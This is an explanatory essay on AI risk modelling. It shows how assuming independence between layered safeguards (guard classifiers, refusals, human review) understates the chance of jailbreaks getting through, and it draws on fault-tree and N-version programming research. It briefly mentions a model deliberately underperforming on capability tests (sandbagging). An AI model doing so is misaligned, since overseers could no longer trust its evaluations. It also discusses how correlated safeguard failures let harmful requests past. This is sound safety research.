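# Shared causes of failure in AI harm trees: when safeguards and risk steps are not independent

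## What a harm tree multiplies, and what independence means

A harm tree is a diagram that breaks a harm caused with or by an AI system into smaller events: the steps that lead to the harm and the safeguards that fail to stop it. An analyst gives each event a probability and combines these into one figure for the harm. Engineers used this method for missiles and nuclear reactors long before anyone applied it to AI. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote the *Fault Tree Handbook* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) updated it for NASA as *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*. According to the later handbook, an early Apollo estimate of the chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back was so low that NASA gave up quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident.

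*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) treats risk as the product of three terms: how often something sets off a chain of events, the probability that the whole chain then happens, and the size of the harm at the end. A harm tree gives the second term. The problem of independence arises in this term because it is usually itself a product of several probabilities.

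### One request and four safeguards

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for working code to break into a company's network. The assistant was built from a base model, a pretrained model that a developer can turn into an assistant, a guard or a judge by further training or prompting. A guard model classifies prompts, outputs or actions as allowed or not. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

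Four safeguards stand between this request and its answer, and each has a miss probability, the chance that it lets a harmful case through. An input classifier (a guard model) reads the request and misses 0.05 of harmful ones. The assistant itself fails to refuse 0.10. An output classifier reads the draft answer and misses 0.05. A human reviewer reads every exchange before the answer goes out and misses 0.20. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody measured them on a real product. The code reaches the user only if all four safeguards miss, and multiplying gives

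0.05 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.00005,

or one harmful request in 20,000. If attackers send a million such requests a year, 50 get through.

To calculate that figure with a fault tree, the analyst works backwards from an undesired outcome, called the top event (here, "attack code reaches the user"). The analyst identifies its possible immediate causes, then the possible immediate causes of each of those, and stops at the basic events, which are assigned probabilities directly. Gates join the levels. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, and the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one does. The four misses sit under an AND gate. If the company had also left a test version of the assistant online with no safeguards, the tree would need an OR gate on top, since the code could reach the user past the four safeguards or through the test version.

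A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. With the forgotten test version included, the tree has two minimal cut sets, the four misses together and the test version left open alone. Even before putting in any numbers, an analyst can see that a cut set with one member is a weak link. Stamatelatos and colleagues also advise suspicion of a cut set whose members are alike, such as several identical valves, because a single manufacturing defect can disable them all and leave the redundancy worth little. The same warning applies to the four misses if the two guard models and the assistant among them share a base model.

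The same handbook calls top-event probabilities of one in a billion or lower "fictitious", and says they generally show only that the analyst has missed more likely routes. The forgotten test version is one such route. If its probability were one in a thousand, it would contribute twenty times as much as the four safeguards failing together, however carefully someone had estimated those four failure probabilities.

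An event tree runs forwards from a single starting event and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails. Teaching material from the University of Idaho recommends event trees above all for accidents with several safeguards, and most AI products have several. The example (without the test version) starts with 100,000 harmful requests. The input classifier lets 5,000 past. The assistant answers 500 of those, the output classifier passes 25 of the answers, and the reviewer approves 5. Five in 100,000 is the same 0.00005. But the second step applied the assistant's failure rate on all harmful requests, 0.10, to the 5,000 that had already passed the input classifier.

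### Independence, conditional probability and common cause

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability of B among the cases in which A occurs. With it, the exact rule for an AND gate with two events is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A).

By the same rule, the probability that four events all happen is the probability of A, times that of B given A, times that of C given A and B, times that of D given all three. This holds whether or not the events are related. Two events are independent when the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other, so that P(B|A) = P(B). An analyst can replace the conditional probabilities with each safeguard's overall miss rate and multiply only if the safeguards' misses are independent. With four safeguards, this means that a miss by the reviewer must be equally likely whichever of the other three have missed, and likewise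 for each of the others. Independence between every pair of safeguards does not guarantee this.

When one failure makes another more likely, the dependence is positive and the true joint probability exceeds the product of the separate probabilities. Dependence can also be negative. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* describes two machines that heat or shake each other, so while one is down for repair, the other runs in better conditions and fails less. A developer might aim for something similar by training an output classifier on exactly the requests that the input classifier lets through. However, Rausand regards positive dependence as the usual concern in risk analysis.

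One source of dependence is a common cause, a single event or condition that makes several components fail or makes their failure more likely. Rausand splits a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several did. He treats the search for coupling factors as a search for similarities, such as the same design, software, procedures or staff. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) give an example from AI in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. If an input classifier cannot parse a transliteration of Telugu, the output classifier cannot parse it either, so multiplying miss rates measured in English gives the wrong figure for an Indian deployment. The root cause is that the classifier cannot read the text, and the coupling factor is whatever gave both classifiers the same gap, perhaps similar training data.

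Even a small share of failures with a common cause can make it much more likely that redundant components all fail together. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* (PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment) describes a common cause as something that "defeats redundancy" where the redundant parts are similar. Stamatelatos and colleagues give an example with three redundant components, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. If they fail independently, the probability that all three fail is one in a billion. If 1% of failures come from a cause that takes out all three, the probability rises to about one in a hundred thousand, which is ten thousand times higher. Engineers call that 1% a beta factor.

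Safeguards can also miss the same requests without any common cause, because some requests are hard for every safeguard, however differently their developers built them. The design can also create dependence. If the reviewer in the example saw only the exchanges that a classifier had flagged, instead of all of them, a request that both classifiers missed would never reach the reviewer. The conditional miss probability at that step would be 1 instead of 0.20, and the result would be 0.00025, five times the original figure. Analysts could find this dependence from a diagram of which exchanges each safeguard sees, without estimating a correlation.

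### How much a correlation changes the product

Phi measures the dependence between two safeguards as a single number. It is the correlation between their results on the same harmful requests, with each miss scored 1 and each catch scored 0. Phi is 0 when the results are uncorrelated and at most 1. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which measures how defences against jailbreaks fail together, distinguishes whether two safeguards are weak on the same behaviours when each is attacked alone from whether a single prompt gets past both. A harm tree needs the single-prompt result because one prompt meets every layer in a deployed product.

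If the two miss probabilities are p1 and p2, then

P(both) = p1 p2 + phi × sqrt(p1(1−p1) p2(1−p2)).

The formula is exact for two events because it rearranges the definition of phi, which is the excess of the joint probability over the product, divided by that square root. In the example, each of the two classifiers has a miss probability of 0.05. If phi is 0.3, the product is 0.0025, the square root is 0.0475, and 0.3 times the square root is 0.01425. The sum is 0.01675, nearly seven times the product. Dividing by 0.05 gives the conditional probability, which is about a third. The output classifier therefore misses about a third of the harmful requests that the input classifier let through, though it misses only a twentieth of harmful requests overall. If the assistant's refusal and the reviewer stay independent of everything else, the probability for the whole example rises from 0.00005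 to 0.000335, or from 5 requests in 100,000 to about 33.

A phi of 0.3 would be mild in ordinary social-science data, but it is not mild for rare failures. The scale can also mislead because phi cannot reach 1 when the two miss probabilities differ. For the input classifier (0.05) and the reviewer (0.20), the maximum is about 0.46, and at that value the reviewer misses every request that gets past the classifier. Someone who read a measured 0.46 as "moderate" would wrongly assume that the reviewer stops some of those requests.

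The worked example's phi of 0.3 is at the low end of the range found in a study cited by *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026). The study tested seven layered safeguards and found positive phi, from 0.30 to 0.75, in all fifteen pairs the researchers could measure. More cases got past the layers jointly than multiplication predicted. The range may not carry over to a product built mostly from language models, because the sample was small and only one of the safeguards was a language model acting as a judge. Most of the association disappeared when the researchers sorted the cases by difficulty, which helps explain why the layers fail together. Sorting does not lower the joint miss rate of a deployed product, however, because the product receives easy and hard requests mixed.

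### Why AND gates suffer and OR gates mostly do not

Dependence works on the two kinds of gate in opposite directions. The exact probability for an OR gate is p1 + p2 − P(both), so anything that makes the events coincide more often lowers it. For two events at 0.05 each:

| Phi | AND gate: both occur | OR gate: at least one occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0975 |
| 0.3 | 0.0168 | 0.0833 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

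Going from no correlation to complete dependence raises the AND gate's probability by a factor of twenty and lowers the OR gate's by a little less than half. An analyst who assumes independence at an OR gate therefore overestimates its probability if the true dependence is positive. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that simply adding the probabilities, which gives 0.10 here, is never too low for an OR gate, whatever the dependence. They give no such guarantee for multiplying the probabilities at an AND gate, where the true value may be far above the product.

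So a careless independence assumption is tolerable in a harm tree made up mainly of alternative routes to a harm, but not in one made up mainly of stacked safeguards. The more safeguards a product has on paper, the more of its tree lies under AND gates. Steps that an attacker must complete also go under AND gates. For the break-in to happen, the user must both get the code and make it work, and a user skilled enough to write a successful jailbreak is probably better than average at using the result.

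### When an event tree allows for dependence

In principle, an event tree can handle all of this because each branch has its own conditional probability. Stamatelatos and colleagues state that the probability of each event in a sequence is conditional on the events before it. They also say that where dependence matters in a fault tree, the analyst should define the second input to an AND gate as "B given A". Their example is a leak of hydrazine, a rocket fuel. The last step in the tree uses the probability that the fuel explodes given that a leak has occurred and is large enough to explode, rather than the general chance of an explosion on a spacecraft.

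An analyst who draws an event tree but copies each safeguard's general miss rate onto its branches is still assuming independence. Suppose tests on the requests that actually reach each safeguard found a miss rate of 0.25 instead of 0.10 for the assistant, 0.30 instead of 0.05 for the output classifier, and 0.40 instead of 0.20 for the reviewer. The product would be 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.0015, thirty times the independent figure, and a million requests would produce 1,500 successes instead of 50. Each safeguard's overall miss rate could be the same in both cases, so testing the safeguards separately would not reveal the difference.

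Measuring the conditional rates takes a lot of data. If the figures that assume independence were right, a tester would have to send 100,000 harmful requests through the first three layers to collect 25 cases for testing the reviewer, and 25 cases are too few to tell a miss rate of 0.20 from one of 0.30 with any confidence. Stronger early layers leave even fewer cases for testing the later ones. This makes it tempting to use the general miss rate instead, since a tester can measure it on any harmful request.

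## Where AI risk models and safety cases assume independence

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that "most current models simply assume parameter independence, but this assumption is rarely justified". The paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, and its co-authors include Malcolm Murray and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, who have each led an attempt to adapt risk assessment to AI. Those two attempts treat the steps within one attack more carefully than the quotation suggests, but they assume independence at other points.

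In their published safety frameworks, most AI developers name a level of dangerous capability, test for it, and promise certain safeguards once a model reaches it. They do not multiply probabilities to estimate risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that this scheme cannot show how far the safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are enough. A developer who decides that several layers of safeguards are sufficient together has also made some judgement about how often they fail together, but the scheme does not require developers to record it.

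Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask assessors to trace how a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting could lead to harm. The assessor then puts each scenario in a broad band of likelihood, without giving an exact probability. In their review of this work, Murray and colleagues quote its likelihood formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused).

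Each term is conditional on the one before, so the formula holds whether or not the events are independent. The difficulty is in the last term, which covers every safeguard and every step after the misuse begins. An assessor who estimated it by multiplying separate miss rates would be assuming independence again. Wide bands hide some of the resulting error. In the running example, a phi of 0.3 between the two classifiers raised the probability nearly sevenfold, which would move the scenario up by at most one band if each band covered a factor of ten. The three redundant components with a 1% beta factor would move up four bands.

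### Conditioning each step on the one before

Murray and colleagues chose a Bayesian network as their main tool because they judged fault trees and event trees "less good at handling feedback, shared causes, and parameter uncertainty". A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each event to the events whose probabilities depend on it.

They then kept the network simple. They say that when several steps share a cause, such as the attacker's skill, a modeller can add that cause to the network as a common parent. For causes nobody can identify, they mention copulas, functions that join separate probability distributions with a chosen amount of dependence. They "decided against using these more advanced methods" in their cyber example, which does not quite agree with their later statement that the method handles shared causes by adding common parents. The shared parents that Murray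 and colleagues describe in the cyber paper are scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and they describe none for attacker skill.

The cyber paper covers nine kinds of attack. For each step, the experts estimate the chance of success given that the previous step succeeded and that the attacker has an AI system with a certain benchmark score. The model multiplies these conditional probabilities to get the probability of the whole attack. If an attacker can try several techniques in the same attack and needs only one to work, the model uses an OR gate and assumes that the techniques succeed or fail independently. This overestimates the chance of success if the outcomes are positively dependent. If the attacker has to pick a single technique, the model uses a "CHOICE" gate.

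The method also allows for dependence caused by differences between experts. Its final estimate comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws a value for every factor, taking all the values in each run from the same expert. Suppose one expert gives each of two steps a probability of 0.2 and another gives each 0.8. Keeping each expert's answers together gives an average joint probability of 0.34, while mixing them freely gives 0.25. Within one expert's answers, though, the simulation appears to draw each value separately. An expert who doubts whether benchmark scores mean anything for real intrusions has the same doubt about every step, and separate draws do not capture that connection.

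Under the heading "Independence", Murray and colleagues say they make "a few simplifying assumptions" and, for computational reasons, do not condition every node on all the others.

### A ransomware chain with its shared causes marked

The only scenario that human experts estimated in full is a ransomware attack. A criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public-facing web application, steals and encrypts its data, and demands payment. The table lists the six steps for which Murray and colleagues sought estimates, with the success rates they assume when AI gives no useful help. They did not mark causes shared between steps, but most of the causes below appear in the reasons their human and simulated experts gave.

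| Step | Success rate without AI | Factor it may share a cause with | Possible common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access (exploit the flaw) | 0.60 | Execution | The group's skill at adapting attack code to a target |
| Execution (run malicious code) | 0.50 | Impact | Security software that monitors the company's machines |
| Privilege escalation (gain administrator rights) | 0.70 | Lateral movement | Badly configured accounts and systems |
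| Lateral movement (reach other machines) | 0.65 | Cost of recovery | A network with no internal barriers |
| Impact (encrypt the data) | 0.80 | Financial theft | Lack of good backups |
| Financial theft (the victim pays) | about 0.30 | Size of the ransom | The victim's finances, insurance and backups |

Backups are the clearest case. The simulated experts name offline backups as one of the main reasons why encryption fails to achieve its purpose. They also list backups among the reasons a victim refuses to pay and the limits on how much it pays. A company with no backups is therefore more exposed at three points in the model.

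A published number marked in the table may still be right, because a conditional estimate may already include the shared cause. The payment rate probably does, because statistics on ransom payments count companies that attackers have already extorted and leave out those whose defences stopped the attack earlier. The scenario also fixes the type of attacker and the size of the company, which removes some of the variation that would otherwise link the steps. But companies of 75 to 250 employees still differ a great deal in how well they protect themselves.

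The AI system itself may be another shared cause in every row. The human experts disagreed about whether an AI that is better at hacking would also be better at negotiating a ransom. One view was that capabilities used to improve together, but that newer training methods can produce a system with strong technical skills that writes no better than before.

### Whether conditional probabilities solve the problem

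In principle, conditional probabilities can account for shared causes in a chain of risk steps. A chain of ten steps needs only ten of them, one per step, however the causes are related. Any objection therefore has to be about whether the probabilities experts supply are really conditional on the earlier steps.

The first difficulty is that conditioning each step only on the previous one can understate the probability that all steps succeed. Suppose half of all criminal groups are skilled and succeed at each of three steps with probability 0.8, while the other half succeed with probability 0.2. Skill is the only thing that links the steps. Each step has an overall success rate of 0.5, so multiplying these rates gives 0.125. The true probability is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 0.26. Conditioning each step only on the previous one gives 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.68, or about 0.23.

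If a group can attempt a step only after succeeding at all the earlier ones, the shortcut gives exactly 0.26, because everyone who has passed the second step has also passed the first. Murray and colleagues justify the shortcut on the grounds that one failed step ends the attack, which works for steps in a strict order. They also note that real attackers use tactics in varying orders and repeat them, so the shortcut can introduce some error, though in this example far less than plain multiplication does.

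The experts' task is the greater difficulty. Murray and colleagues asked for conditional values, and the workshop record suggests that at least some experts gave them. Several put the chance of successful encryption near 100% for the most capable AI, reasoning that a group that had got that far would know the company's systems well. However, the sample question in the method paper is how likely a criminal group with a given AI is to develop a type of malware, with no reference to an earlier step.

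To give a correct conditional probability for a step, an expert also has to account for which groups reach it. Some of the experts expected AI to help the weaker groups most. In the example above, suppose AI raises the unskilled groups' chance from 0.2 to 0.6 at the first step and from 0.2 to 0.3 at the second, and leaves the skilled groups unchanged. The chance that a group passes both steps rises from 0.34 to 0.41. But the conditional probability at the second step falls from 0.68 to about 0.59, because unskilled groups now make up a larger share of those that reach it. An expert who raises that probability because AI helps at the second step has made a natural mistake.

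Each expert had to supply 50 estimates for this scenario, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability, each with a range and a rationale. For tactics that an attacker uses several times, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts must consider all the occurrences at once, which may make the estimates less accurate. They also report that one of the nine experts gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently having ignored it. This was an isolated mistake, but remembering a baseline is much easier than tracking how the pool of attackers changes over six steps.

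For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by playing five security experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities stayed within 6% of the human ones on average. This suggests that it can imitate human estimates, but is little evidence of whether either group conditioned correctly. The five simulated experts also share one model's misconceptions, and Murray and colleagues suggest that the characters may be too alike to produce a real range of opinion. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the model is estimating the risk of the same kind of system as itself.

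### Dependence outside the chain

The cyber models have four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability of a successful attack, and the damage per success. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure how the number of attackers varies with the probability of success, although they expect easier attacks to attract more people. Similarly, some of the human experts thought that a group that gets further into a network causes more expensive damage.

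Multiplying the averages of factors understates the expected harm when the factors rise together. If two factors are each equally likely to be 1 or 3, and always take the same value, their product averages 5, while the product of their averages is 4. Using the benchmark score as a common parent captures the correlation that comes from AI capability, but not correlation from other causes.

The cyber models also leave out the AI developer's safeguards and assume that attackers have full access to the system. Murray and colleagues defend this because determined attackers can currently get past most safeguards, and they suggest adding a factor later for the probability of obtaining access. Multiplying the existing estimates by that factor would again assume independence. Groups that get past the safeguards are probably more skilled than average, so the later steps would need new estimates for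 those groups.

The estimates for all nine scenarios share another source of error because they rely on tests of what an AI system can do. If the testers fail to bring out its full ability, or the system deliberately underperforms (which researchers call sandbagging), every estimate will be too low, and adding more scenarios would not average the error away. Murray and colleagues call this "a massive common cause of underestimation" and expect it to outweigh any other parameter once a model includes it.

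### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Some researchers have tried to assign probabilities to the claims in a safety case and combine them. For example, according to a review by Murray and colleagues, *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) combines evidence about threats with evidence about how well safeguards work into one estimate of risk. Murray and colleagues also warn that simple ways of combining the probabilities often rest on "problematic assumptions of independence among arguments".

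As with the two kinds of gate, the direction of the error depends on whether the conclusion needs every claim to be true or only one argument to hold. If it needs ten claims, each held with 95% confidence, multiplying gives only 60%. If the claims are either all true or all false, the right figure is 95%, so assuming independence makes the safety case look weaker than it is. When any one of several arguments would be enough, assuming independence makes the case look stronger than it is. Two arguments that each leave 10% doubt would together leave 1% if they were independent, but 10% if the doubt in both comes from the same test results.

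An argument that layered safeguards prevent misuse has this second form, because only one layer needs to catch each harmful request. Assuming independence therefore understates the risk in the kind of safety case that developers would write for a stack of classifiers and refusals. Jackson and colleagues recommend using risk models as evidence in safety cases, and a safety case that did this would also rely on any independence assumption in the risk model.

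### The cost of modelling dependence

Jackson and colleagues explain why modellers do not include every correlation between parameters. Five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters have 45. Modellers would have to estimate each correlation, and the uncertainty in those estimates may defeat the purpose of including the correlations.

Jackson and colleagues describe a proposal to represent attack and defence together in a larger Bayesian network by adding defences as events. This approach has similar problems. A yes/no event with ten yes/no parents needs 1,024 conditional probabilities unless the modeller simplifies it. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent a defender responding to an attacker who then responds to the defender.

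This is a good argument against estimating 45 correlations but a weaker one against adding two or three shared causes that the experts have already named. In the ransomware chain, one yes/no event for whether the victim has working backups would link the last two steps and the size of the ransom.

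## Why separately built models make the same mistakes

An analyst can add working backups to a tree as an event because a company either has them or does not. When components fail together only because some inputs are hard for all of them, the analyst has no such event to add. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make programs safer by writing several versions of each.

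### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. A computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority answer. If versions fail independently, three versions that each fail once in a thousand runs give a wrong majority about three times in a million. Airbus put two separately written programs into the slat and flap controls of the A310.

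Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases and compared its 241 outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

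Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, when about 126 would be expected if failures were independent and occurred at the observed rates. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them too. If these two programs had failed independently, less than one shared failure would be expected. Phi for this pair is 0.59, the highest value possible given their failure rates.

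About half of the faults turned up in two or more programs. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which can be done by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180. This made one program fail in 231 cases and another in 37 of the same cases. Knight and Leveson found nothing unclear in the specification and blamed the programmers' poor grasp of geometry.

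Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result for years. They argued that the student programmers had followed a casual process and tested too little, and that stricter methods would have removed most of the faults. Their own study of six programs in six languages had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before the programs were accepted.

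*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because a voter compares outputs. Some programs in the experiment failed on the same inputs because of faults that looked unrelated. Identical faults can also cause few shared failures. Four programmers made the same mistake about comparing angles, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times.

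Knight and Leveson also pointed to a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, published by Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The team included John Kelly, one of the critics. According to Knight and Leveson, the experiment reached the same conclusion. It is better evidence than either side's opinion of the other's methods, though students again wrote the programs.

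Groups of three programs failed on average about 40 times in a million, which was still about 17 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed about once in a million.

### Difficulty that varies from input to input

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how such failures arise without any contact between programmers. They imagined the whole population of programs that people might write for a task. The difficulty of an input is the proportion of those programs that fail on it. Now draw two programs at random. On an input with difficulty d, each fails with probability d, and since the draws are independent, both fail with probability d². Averaging over all inputs gives the mean of d². The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean,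 so

P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The mean difficulty is the average failure rate of a single program, so the first term is the rate at which programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard. When difficulty varies, separately written programs therefore fail together more often, on average, than they would if their failures were independent.

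Suppose two components each fail half the time on the same tenth of inputs and never on the rest. Each then fails on 5% of all inputs. If their failures on the hard inputs are independent, both fail on a quarter of those, or 2.5% of all inputs. Multiplying the two overall failure rates gives only 0.25%. The difference, 0.0225, is the variance in failure probability across inputs. The correlation between the failures, phi, is 0.47. The two classifiers in the running example could fail this way even if they shared no weights, training data or staff.

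More components help much less than they seem to:

| Components, each failing 5% of the time | All fail, if independent | All fail, if the same tenth of inputs is hard for all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 0.00000625 | 0.00625 |

Each new component halves the joint failure rate, whereas an independent one would cut it twentyfold. In the running example, suppose that the assistant fails to refuse 55% of the hard requests and 5% of the others, and that the reviewer misses 65% and 15%. Their overall failure rates are still 0.10 and 0.20. All four safeguards then miss 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.5 × 0.65 of the requests, or about 0.0089, which is about 180 times the original 0.00005.

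Eckhardt and Lee analyzed a milder case, in which programs fail twice in 10,000 runs on average and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. Five programs that decide by majority vote fail about a hundred times less often than one program. If their failures were independent, they would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with five if failures were independent.

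A larger voting panel is also more likely to get an input wrong if more than half of all programs fail on it. In a stack of safeguards, by contrast, one catch is enough, so adding a safeguard never raises the joint miss rate, provided it does not change how the others behave.

The formula describes the average over many possible pairs of programs. A particular pair may, by chance, fail on entirely different inputs, which Eckhardt and Lee compare to a fair coin landing heads twice.

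### Methods that find different inputs hard

Difficulty in this sense belongs to a population of builders as much as to the input. A problem in geometry is hard for programmers who have forgotten their geometry. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, therefore let two versions come from different methods, each with its own difficulty for every input. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the methods might differ in programming language or in testing and analysis techniques. The same averaging now gives

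P(both fail) = (mean difficulty for A) × (mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties.

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative.

Two components might each fail half the time on their own hard tenth of inputs and never on the rest. If the hard tenth is the same for both, they fail together on 2.5% of inputs. If the two tenths overlap only as much as chance would make them, 1% of inputs are hard for both, and the components fail together on 0.25% of inputs, the same rate as if their failures were independent. If the tenths do not overlap, the components never fail together. A designer can therefore do better than independence, and Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* shows the same for redundant systems more generally.

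Real methods may not differ that much. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of image classifier on the same photographs. The errors of two convolutional networks, a design suited to images, were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of other kinds of model, such as random forests. When the researchers further trained eight language models on one set of financial news, the correlations were more widespread, which they attributed to the models' similar architecture. The image tests used only 500 pictures per dataset, but their results fit Littlewood and Miller's view that a difference in method matters more than a difference in author. Li and colleagues compared the widest range of methods on house prices, and none of the correlations they reported there was negative.

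Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that diverse versions increase reliability, but no agreement on how much, and they considered it hard to assess the dependence between two actual versions. Testing does not fully solve this. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that the failure rates required of life-critical software are so low that no experiment could justify assuming versions fail independently.

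### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with the idea again. The doubt about whether separately written versions fail independently also applies when the components are language models. Products often combine models from different companies in the belief that their mistakes will differ.

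Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes in two public collections of multiple-choice results, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, the average pair chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger collection and 60% in the smaller. Random choices among the wrong answers would match 13% and 33% of the time. One model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

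Pairs of models from the same company gave matching wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points in the larger collection and 2 in the smaller. In the larger collection, where the architecture was public, sharing an architecture added about 8 points. After allowing for these factors, more accurate pairs still gave matching wrong answers more often. In the smaller collection, accuracy had a larger effect than coming from the same company. Choosing the best model from each of several companies is therefore a poor way to get models that make different mistakes.

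Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so comparing models with random picking makes the overlap in their errors look larger than a stricter baseline would. But being drawn to the same wrong answers is part of the problem. If models guessed at hard questions, their wrong answers would vary widely, and these do not vary much. The overlap also distorts grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, it overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

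The 42% and 60% figures can't be used as conditional miss probabilities in a harm tree. Both are calculated only from questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often one model fails when the other does. Also, a guard model can miss a harmful request only by allowing it, so two guards that both miss always give the same wrong answer.

### Nine judges and the Kish formula

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often models are wrong on the same items. Nine models from seven families served as judges, classifying 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. The judges were wrong about a third of the time, partly because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree.

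The average phi between two judges' errors was 0.391. Kohli converted this into a number of effective votes with a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish devised for surveys:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average phi),

where k is the number of judges. If phi is 0, nine judges count as nine, and if it is 1, they count as one. Here the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. The formula also sets a ceiling. However many judges with this average phi join the panel, the effective number cannot exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

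Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached the right majority about 94% of the time. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. In Kohli's two other sentence tests and a test of choosing the better of two answers, the panel had between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes, and the best single judge beat it each time. Changing the wording or the order of the labels made little difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average phi to 0.456.

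The Kish number measures how much a panel gains by averaging. For a stack of safeguards, the number of items that every judge got wrong is a better measure. In the same experiment, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Two independent judges with the panel's average error rate would both be wrong on about 106 items, and three would all be wrong on about 34. By this measure, too, the nine judges are worth between two and three independent ones.

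In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Judges from the same family had an average phi only 0.047 higher than judges from different families. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes, fewer than the full panel was worth.

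Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the shortfall in accuracy to shared difficulty, or 13.5% when he sorted items into ten levels of difficulty instead of three. He measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, whereas Eckhardt and Lee's formula uses difficulty for the population the components come from, here language models. A sentence pair that a hundred people find obvious may still mislead most models. The remainder may therefore include difficulty specific to models, but the 6.8% figure does not show how much. The result does show that an analyst cannot sort cases by how hard they look to people and then treat the models' errors as independent within each group.

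Sorting by difficulty removed most of the association in the seven-safeguard study cited in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. But that study used different tasks and components, and the choice of measure may explain part of the difference in results.

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth four to six independent votes on the same sentence tests. The comparison is rough because the estimate comes from drawing labels at random from the pool for each item, which treats annotators as interchangeable. Still, it suggests that people and models find somewhat different items hard, or at least that people vary more than models do.

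### Forecasting errors

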